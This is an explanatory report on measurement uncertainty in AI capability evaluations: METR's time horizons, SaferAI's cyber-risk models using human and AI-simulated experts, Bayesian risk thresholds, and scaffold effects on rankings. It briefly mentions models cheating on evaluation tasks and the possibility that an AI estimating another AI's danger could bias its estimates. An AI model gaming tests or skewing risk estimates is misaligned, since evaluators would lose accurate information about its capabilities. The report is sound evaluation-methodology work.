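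Some differences between estimates come from errors rather than defensible choices. Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's software penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Small changes in slope matter this much because most of a strong model's results lie on the part of the curve above 50%. If the data fix a model's 80% horizon at 70 minutes, for example, a slope of 0.60 gives a 50% horizon of 11.8 hours, while a slope of 0.65 gives 9.8 hours.

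Someone deciding whether to trust a model with critical work, or whether an attacker could rely on it, might want the 99% horizon instead. According to an estimate in the note for METR, measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

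### Human times as an uncertain input

METR treats the human time for each task as exact in its calculation. To measure these times, it pays contractors to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The contractors are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For times of 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. Using ordinary averages throughout would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

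Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are much scarcer among the longest tasks. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

METR estimated how accurate its measured times and its staff's estimates are. It compared the times of people who had completed the same task and found that 80% of single timings were within about a factor of 3 of the true length. For some tasks, staff had written down an estimate before anyone completed a timed attempt. Comparing these estimates with the later timings suggested that 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64.

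Averaging several timings reduces the error in a task's estimated length. If METR's description of the noise is right, the geometric mean of four timings has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length.

Even random errors in the human reference times bias the horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR has overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be among the longest. A strong model that completes them gets credit for completing longer tasks than it did. Errors also put some hard tasks among those METR has labelled short, and failures on these hard tasks lower the 80% horizon.

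As a simple check, METR recalculated the horizons with every task time above 8 hours set to 8 hours. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours, and METR takes this as a sign that they do not depend on gross overestimates of the longest task times. But with the cap, a horizon above 8 hours is longer than every task in the data, so it depends on the fitted curve keeping the same shape beyond 8 hours. The cap also does not correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a task that METR lists at 6 hours but that really takes 2.

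### Adding noise to estimate its effect

METR also used a statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more errors of the same kind, see how the horizon changes and extend the trend backwards. METR did this in five steps:

1. It estimated the size of the existing errors, with larger errors for expert estimates than for timings and smaller ones where several people had completed the task. It assumed no error in the very short tasks.
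2. It multiplied each task's length by a random factor to add noise. The variance of the added noise was λ times that of the existing noise, so λ = 1 doubled the total variance.
3. It created 200 altered datasets for each value of λ and calculated the horizon in each.
4. It fitted an exponential trend to the results: *altered horizon ÷ observed horizon = exp(b × λ)*.
5. It set λ to −1, which represents data with no noise at all, and so estimated the corrected horizon as *observed horizon × exp(−b)*.

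For Opus 4.6, the fitted trend implied that adding the same amount of noise again would raise the 50% horizon by about 56%. Removing the existing noise should therefore divide the horizon by about 1.56, reducing it from 12 hours to about 7.6.

The correction also brought different curves closer together. The uncorrected figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from METR's corrected values and rounded percentage changes.

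| Curve | Uncorrected, all tasks | Corrected, all tasks | Corrected, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

METR has little confidence in the exact correction, because the method extends a trend into a region where no data can exist. The trend is also uncertain, since the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase across the 200 datasets with λ = 1. Reversing that range gives a reduction of 0 to 60%, and METR says it cannot rule out any value within it. Its rough estimate for frontier models is that the correction lowers the 50% horizon by about 30% and raises the 80% horizon by about 20%. SIMEX also requires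 the analyst to know the size and form of the existing errors, which METR estimated from a limited set of repeated timings.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside its confidence intervals. That is true of each choice alone, but their effects can add up. Using only private tasks and applying the noise correction puts Opus 4.6's horizon slightly below the original lower limit of 5.3 hours on two of the four curves. This makes the lower end of the interval more plausible than the interval alone suggests, though it doesn't show that 5 hours is right and 12 is wrong.

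### Errors that the timings share

SIMEX deals with errors that vary independently from task to task, but not with an error that affects all the human times in the same way. If every task time is twice as long as it should be, the horizon will be too, and neither the bootstrap nor a larger suite would reveal the error.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) compared the effects of these two kinds of error. Including the uncertainty in individual human times widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

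METR calculates task lengths from successful human attempts alone, which may be one source of systematic error. If three people finish a task in 4 hours and two give up after 10, the recorded length is 4 hours. Survival analysis, a family of methods from medical statistics, would treat each failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than 10 hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

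METR left out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In those cases, the stopping time is weak evidence of how long the task takes. Whether it is better to exclude or include a failed attempt depends on why the person stopped.

Other conventions lengthen the recorded times, which raises the horizon. The note for METR points out that top engineers, such as staff at AI companies, would finish faster than the contractors did. METR also thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the contractors lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

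### Why estimates become less certain near the end of a suite

Each source of uncertainty has more effect when a suite is close to saturation, meaning that the strongest models succeed at most of its tasks. These models fail so few tasks that the data show where their success rates begin to fall but not where those rates become low. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and at that length a curve with Opus 4.6's approximate values still predicts a success rate above one third.

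When a model fails few long tasks, the 50% point depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on results for much shorter tasks. If a bootstrap sample omits several of the long tasks that the model failed, the curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the length of the longest task in the suite. This is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is much farther from the estimate than the lower end. The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times.

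Adding long tasks is the direct remedy. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. It also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table gives the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
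| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

The upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. GPT-5's interval did not narrow relative to its estimate, because its horizon was already well within the range of the old suite.

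The estimates changed as well. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, to below its old interval. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but three models that it ran on the new suite with both the old and new software had nearly the same horizons with each. It therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the quantity being estimated changed along with the estimates. This was possible because METR had no strict rule for which tasks belonged in the suite.

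The improvement ended with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and whose upper limit was again more than five times the estimate. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. Such a measurement can still support a lower bound on capability, but it shows little about how far the model is above that bound. When METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of cheating added an even larger uncertainty.

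METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks give strong models more chances to fail, but open-ended tasks need human judges, whose disagreements are another source of error.

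### Outside critics and METR's replies

Some critics accept METR's calculations but dispute what can be inferred from the horizon about real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the horizon with data on how AI models perform inside Google and OpenAI. It calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's results gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

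OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of these two ranges has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, in line with Naam's figure. The choice of reliability level alone therefore changes the horizon about eightfold.

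Naam's comparison also mixes two kinds of human time. METR's contractors are new to each task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to factors of about three and four. The remaining gaps would still be important, and they could come from the greater messiness of real work, errors in the extrapolation, or both.

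METR made many of the same points before Naam did. In a note, one of the original study's authors warns that METR's tasks are isolated, clearly specified and automatically graded, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. The author also reports that time horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author had "no idea" whether the true horizon for Opus 4.5, which METR first estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

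The author defends the long-run trend more firmly than any single model's horizon, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's results support this, as doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a capability threshold concerns the level one model has reached, and a reliable growth rate does little to reduce uncertainty about that level.

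### What good human baselining requires

Human baselining means having people attempt an evaluation's tasks to provide a reference for AI performance. Evaluators must first decide which people the evaluation is meant to represent. A novice, a contractor and a specialist can take very different times on the same task, so a statement such as "the model can do 10 hours of hacking work" means little unless the evaluator specifies who would take 10 hours to do it.

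The evaluator also has to decide which tools people may use while being timed. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post about a different benchmark, notes that METR allowed people to use AI assistance on the RE-Bench tasks. This assistance makes people faster, which shortens the recorded task lengths and lowers the AI model's measured time horizon. Evaluators who update a suite over several years need to keep this rule constant or record which timings came from people with AI assistance.

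Timing more attempts at each task reduces the random error in its estimated length. With METR's estimate of the noise, the time from one successful attempt has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. The factor falls to about 2 with two successful attempts and about 1.5 with six. The longest tasks should be timed first, because they have the most influence on the horizons of strong models and the fewest measurements. Two successful attempts at each of METR's 26 untimed long tasks would take people at least 416 hours in total, assuming METR's estimates of the tasks' lengths are right and nobody fails.

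Where timing people on a task is too expensive, several experts can independently estimate how long it would take a person. They should also estimate some tasks that people will later be timed on, so that the evaluator can measure the experts' accuracy and correct any consistent bias.

Evaluators should assign people to tasks at random within the relevant field. ErnestScribbler suspects that more skilled people may have attempted METR's harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort both the horizons and the trend. Testing this requires the individual timings and some record of whose they were. Evaluators should therefore record every attempt, including how long each failed attempt lasted and why the person stopped, and share anonymised records with outside analysts.

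These problems apply to dangerous-capability evaluations. If the AI Security Institute's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones is as uncertain as METR's expert estimates, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 5 and 80 hours. An evaluator who reports that a model completed a 20-hour attack should also give that range.

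## Estimated inputs in models that turn capability into risk

Evaluators can time people on a hacking task, but to estimate how much harm an AI model would cause, they need inputs that are much harder to measure, such as how many criminals would use it and how much more often they would succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates such inputs for nine kinds of cyberattack. The lead author and several co-authors work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management.

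### From a benchmark score to expected harm

Each of the nine risk models covers one combination of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware attacks on small companies. It multiplies four factors:

*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack*

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining access to a network or spreading through it. The probability of success is a product too:

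*probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …*

Suppose an attack has four steps, with a 40% chance of success at the first and 50% at each of the others. The whole attack then succeeds 5% of the time. If an AI model added 10 percentage points at every step, the attack would succeed 10.8% of the time, more than twice as often. Some steps allow a choice of techniques. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and an independent 20% chance through a software flaw has a 44% chance if he can try both, but at most 30% if he can try only one.

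The researchers first estimated every factor assuming attackers get no significant help from AI. They used crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review on a small scale in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

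They then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They used the hardest task an AI model can solve as the indicator of capability, and calculated harm at two levels. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The second was saturation, where a model reliably solves every task.

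### How experts supply the missing numbers

No dataset shows how many more people would attempt ransomware attacks if an AI model could solve a particular Cybench task, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine took part. These experts estimated the value of each factor if attackers had full access to a hypothetical AI model that solves a given task more than nine times in ten, does at least as well on easier tasks and usually fails on harder ones.

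The researchers used a modified Delphi study, in which experts first made estimates separately, then discussed them online with experienced forecasters leading, and finally gave revised estimates privately. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The risk model for ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five levels of capability, so each expert had to give as many as 50 estimates per round. To reduce the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

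The next task was to turn each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities they fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage they fitted a PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m*, a maximum *b*, and this mean:

*mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6*

Finally, they combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, they picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplied the values to get the annual harm.

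Drawing all the values in each simulation run from one expert preserves disagreements that run through every factor. Suppose one expert's estimates imply annual harm of $0.6 million and another's imply $160 million, because the second expert's value for each of the four factors is four times the first's. Using one expert's values in each run gives an average of $80 million. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only $24 million, and three-eighths of the results would be exactly $10 million, a figure that neither expert's estimates imply.

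### How moderate uncertainty in each factor multiplies

Suppose a single expert is 90% sure that the true value of each factor is between half and twice their estimate, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 2.5% to 10% |
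| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $2.5 million to $40 million |

The top of the interval for harm is 16 times the bottom, compared with four times for each factor. With four equally uncertain factors, the combined margin is 2^√4, or a factor of 4 in either direction. The interval would be wider if independent errors did not partly cancel. The average of the distribution is about $14 million, because very high values raise the average more than very low ones reduce it.

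The errors may not be independent. Murray and colleagues note that more people might attempt an attack when its chance of success is higher, but their calculation does not include this relationship. If all four errors in the example were perfectly correlated, the interval would run from $0.6 million to $160 million and the average would rise to about $41 million. Sampling one expert at a time captures the correlation that comes from differences between experts, but within one expert's estimates, the simulation still draws the factors independently once the level of AI capability is set.

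These intervals describe uncertainty about average annual harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. They may also miss rare disasters. If one successful attack in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage, this adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, five times the $200,000 in the table. With 50 successful attacks a year, such a disaster would happen about once every 20 years, and an expert thinking of a typical attack could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk when damage has extreme tails, and recommend modelling those tails separately.

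### Which factor contributes most to the uncertainty

A sensitivity index measures how much one uncertain input contributes to uncertainty in the result. The best known is the Sobol index, which is a share of variance. To calculate it, an analyst holds one factor at a given value, averages the harm over all the others, and repeats this across the factor's possible values:

*Sobol index = variance of those averages ÷ total variance of harm*

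In the example, each of the four factors has a Sobol index of about 19%. Together they add up to 75%, and the remaining 25% of the variance comes from combinations of factors, such as high damage coinciding with many attacks. Because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, a few extreme results can dominate the index.

Borgonovo's delta instead measures the change in the whole distribution. The analyst draws the probability curve for harm twice, once with every factor uncertain and once with a single factor fixed, and measures the area between the curves:

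*delta = half the area between the curves, averaged over the possible values of the fixed factor*

Delta is 0 if knowing the factor would not change the distribution of harm, and it cannot exceed 1. It is just under 0.2 for each factor in the example. Unlike the Sobol index, delta is the same whether the analyst measures harm in dollars or on a logarithmic scale.

Murray and colleagues calculated delta for the four factors in all nine scenarios. They found that fixing any one factor would not explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. Research on a single factor would then have a limited effect. In the example, learning the exact number of actors would narrow the interval for harm only from $2.5–40 million to about $3–33 million.

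However, a sensitivity index reflects only the uncertainty that the experts report. If they are all overconfident about damage, its index will be low even if their estimates are badly wrong. The finding is therefore a poor guide to which factor most needs better data.

### Human and AI-simulated experts

The nine specialists worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also used these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare the two groups.

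The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if all three quantities were 70% lower, total harm would be 97% lower even with the same probability of success. In the full calculation, the human estimates implied much larger increases in harm from AI than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

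The two groups also differed in how their uncertainty changed with capability. The researchers compared the shapes of the distributions after subtracting each one's median and dividing by its interquartile range. The tails of the human experts' distributions became heavier as the hypothetical AI model improved, which makes sense because nobody has seen what attackers would do with a model that solves every task. The tails of the simulated experts' distributions followed no clear pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest for the best AI models of October 2025.

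Five experts simulated by one AI model probably share many of its assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A second round of simulated estimates did not improve the results. The simulated experts also gave some inconsistent answers, estimating a smaller effect for an AI model that could solve harder tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts' judgments of difficulty may have been more accurate than the benchmark's ranking, but also that a particular task's relevance may have swayed their estimates.

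The simulated experts' narrow intervals can even change whether AI appears to increase or reduce harm. AI at the October 2025 level increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce harm in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down, but they also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

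The mean of a PERT distribution depends on its extremes as well as its most likely value. Suppose the baseline for damage runs from $0.1 million to $10 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and therefore a mean of $2.35 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $1.8 million, the mean falls to $1.23 million. The expert's best guess is that AI makes attacks more damaging, yet the calculated average damage falls by almost half. An analyst should check for this effect before concluding that AI reduces the harm from an attack.

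### Weak points in the inputs

Nine volunteers are a small convenience sample, and one of them can greatly change the average. If eight experts expect annual harm of $10 million and the ninth expects $1 billion, the average is $120 million. In the human estimates for the ransomware scenario, the average harm with AI was above the middle half of the distribution, which is what a few very high estimates would produce. An evaluator should therefore report each expert's result as well as the combined distribution.

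The experts also varied in how they expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether those furthest from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect from people who know their colleagues disagree. The correlation for each expert ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

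The baseline data are old and selective. Much of the data comes from the preceding two or three years, when some attackers may already have used AI, which would make the measured effect of AI too small. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. Missing failures make attempts look rarer and more successful than they are. In the earlier example, 1,000 attempts at a 5% success rate produce 50 successful attacks. An analyst who knew of all 50 successes but only 500 attempts would put the rate at 10% and still get the right baseline harm. But if experts then estimated that AI would raise the success rate to 20%, the analyst would calculate $20 million of harm instead of $40 million.

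Neither benchmark tests social engineering, in which attackers manipulate people into giving up information or access. Yet the largest estimated increase in harm at the October 2025 level was for phishing by amateurs. That estimate relied on hacking benchmarks and the simulated experts' views about AI-written emails. It may be right, but the benchmark scores provide little support for it.

Ranking tasks by difficulty adds another approximation. Cybench tasks have a natural measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. For BountyBench, the researchers had an AI model rank the tasks in several ways and combined the rankings. AI models don't always solve tasks in the same order, so "the hardest task solved" can overstate or understate what a model can do.

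The benchmark score is an estimate. If evaluators fail to draw out a model's full ability, every risk model that uses the score will underestimate harm. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if an analyst modeled it explicitly. Their software can accept a range of scores, but the two main results each use a fixed level of capability, so the intervals for harm leave out any gap between measured and full ability.

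The researchers also assume that defenders do not respond to AI with new or better defences, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This may be reasonable for the first months after a release but becomes less so over several years. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities, as if it had no safeguards. Both assumptions tend to make the estimates too high, while weak elicitation and the omission of disasters tend to make them too low. Nobody knows the net effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

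### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the decision instead of the attack. They criticise developers' current thresholds for relying on yes-or-no limits and undefined terms such as "meaningful" assistance. They also object to comparing each new AI model with earlier ones, because this can make rising risk seem normal. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 10%, every one might pass, although together they would have raised it 2.6-fold.

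One proposed model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. The nodes could represent AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences. The last node would give a probability for each level of risk (low, medium, high and intolerable). An analyst could also start with an intolerable outcome and calculate which causes would best explain it.

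SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that follow a single chain of attack. The Berkeley proposal would include more of the surrounding conditions but would need many more inputs. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities. SaferAI avoids this by making each step depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score, but its networks can't be used to answer some questions, such as how the failure of one step changes the probability of another.

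Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, then updating it with real data. Suppose an expert thinks attackers using an AI model would complete some step 30% of the time, and the analyst weights this as 10 observations. If a relevant test then produces 9 successes in 10 attempts, the updated estimate is (3 + 9) ÷ 20, or 60%. If the analyst had weighted the expert's estimate as 100 observations, the result would be (30 + 9) ÷ 110, or 35%. The weight is therefore another uncertain input, and when there is so little test data, it can affect the estimate more than the data does.

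Jackson and colleagues argue that such networks can give meaningful results with scarce data, but warn that there may be too little data to support a complex network. The warning seems more important for a release decision. A network can combine weak evidence consistently and show the sources of that evidence, but the combined probability still depends on guesses about many of the network's links. Even with good probabilities, people would have to decide how much risk is intolerable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society rather than statistics.

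### Comparing risk models when outcomes are missing

Several people who developed the two proposals have since published a joint research agenda, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It is a useful account of what researchers in the field consider unsolved, but it is not an independent assessment of their methods.

Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45, so estimating them all soon becomes impractical. The paper gives this as a practical reason to use fewer parameters. It also reports that some participants doubted whether detailed models are justified when data are sparse, since the detail can make the results seem more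 accurate than they are.

The participants also discussed AI-simulated experts. Some worried that their accuracy was unproven, but there was strong interest in testing them because human experts are scarce and expensive. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when one AI system estimates the danger of another with a similar design. SaferAI's work includes a direct case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 both supplied the simulated estimates and set the state-of-the-art Cybench score. A more capable model might also have reasons to bias its estimates.

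Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give a lower bound on risk because they cover only some possible scenarios. This is reasonable for a total across scenarios if the estimate for each one is sound. But SaferAI's assumptions about defenders and safeguards could make individual estimates too high, so the total may not be a lower bound. A developer that wants to show a risk is below a threshold needs an upper bound, which these methods do not provide.

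One recommendation is to build several risk models with different assumptions and compare the results. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most, and that may be enough to choose a safeguard. Agreement between models is less reassuring if they use the same benchmarks, crime reports and experts, because errors in those sources would affect all of them.

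A risk model's predictions are hard to check directly against actual harm, because the catastrophes of most concern have not happened and records of smaller incidents are poor. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of the model instead. For example, a trial in which novices attempt one step of an attack with and without AI could test the estimated probability for that step, though it would not show how many people would attempt the attack.

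## Separating design effects from input effects

Murray and colleagues varied the inputs of their cyber risk models thousands of times but always used the same benchmarks and calculation structure. A simulation like this cannot show how much the result depends on the design. To find that out, evaluators have to change the design while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing one factor at a time and crossing factors

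The simplest experiment starts from a baseline and changes one design factor at a time, such as the scaffold, the prompt or the token budget. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a set of hacking tasks with and without a debugger, and with two token budgets:

| | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 10% | 15% |
| Debugger | 15% | 60% |

Starting from the top left, either change alone adds 5 percentage points, while both together raise the rate to 60%. That is 40 points above the 20% that the separate effects would add up to, because the model can make little use of the extra tokens without a debugger. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Only a crossed experiment, which tests the factors in combination, can reveal it.

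An average can also hide interactions, because opposite effects on different models can cancel out. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested every combination of six models, four configurations and four benchmarks, and analysed 60,112 answers. The benchmarks measure tendencies such as social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than dangerous capabilities. In one configuration, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. Compared with asking the question directly, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

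A factor's share of the variance can be just as misleading. In Gringras's results, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Yet DeepSeek V3.2's score on a truthfulness benchmark varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations. The scaffold's overall share is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel out, and partly because more than three-quarters of the variation was between individual answers within the same combination of model, scaffold and benchmark.

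Fully crossing five factors with two settings each takes 32 combinations, while changing one factor at a time takes six. A well-chosen half of the 32 is enough to estimate each factor's own effect and every interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

Interactions are also harder to measure precisely. In a two-by-two experiment like the one in the table, the interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of either factor's average effect. If each cell has a standard error of 7 points, as in the earlier example of one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the interaction's standard error is about 14 points. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces this error, but 40 tasks would still be enough to detect only large interactions.

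The computing can be affordable. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost the AI Security Institute about $10 on average, so at that rate running 40 tasks once in each of the four cells would cost about $1,600. The staff time needed to build and debug several good scaffolds probably costs more.

### Variance components and the reliability of a ranking

Generalizability theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, uses crossed data to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The analyst can then predict how reliable a different design would be before running it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) adapted the theory to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Their approach is related to the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3 but adds scaffolds and their interactions.

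They model the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*log-odds of success = overall level + task + model + scaffold + task × model + task × scaffold + model × scaffold*

Each term after the overall level is a random effect with mean zero, and its variance is the variance component for that source. The task × model term, for example, is how much better or worse a model does on a particular task than its general ability and the task's general difficulty would predict. The model × scaffold term describes how well a model suits a scaffold.

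Even when all these terms are known, a single attempt may succeed or fail by chance. The logistic model gives this residual a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The reliability of a ranking of models is then:

*reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + task × model variance ÷ number of tasks + model × scaffold variance ÷ number of scaffolds + residual variance ÷ (number of tasks × number of scaffolds))*

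Reliability is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would get on average over all similar tasks and scaffolds. It ranges from 0, where the measured ranking is pure noise, to 1, where the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds. The formula leaves out the separate effects of tasks and scaffolds because a task that is equally hard for every model does not change the ranking.

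Suppose the variances are 1.0 for the model, 0.4 for task × model, 0.5 for model × scaffold and 3.29 for the residual. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the three error terms are 0.008, 0.25 and 0.033, so the reliability is 1 ÷ 1.291, or 0.77.

| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited tasks, 2 scaffolds | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 17 tasks, 6 scaffolds | 102 | 0.88 |
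| 50 tasks, 6 scaffolds | 300 | 0.91 |

In generalizability theory, such a projection is called a decision study, or D-study. In this example, most of the error comes from having only two scaffolds, and adding tasks cannot remove it. Using six scaffolds and a third as many tasks gives a more reliable ranking with almost the same number of attempts.

### What leaderboard data support

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 general benchmarks for AI agents, none of which is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Most of the data came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each level of reasoning effort for a model as a separate model.

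They found that reliability depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks, while rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. The two differ because a model's good fit with one scaffold is a real advantage for that system but a source of error in a ranking meant to hold across scaffolds.

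Changing the scaffold could also change which model looked best. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds. Their estimates had wide 95% intervals and ranged from 0.15 (0.004 to 0.58) on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on one where agents must reproduce published research.

Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, and on the web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153.

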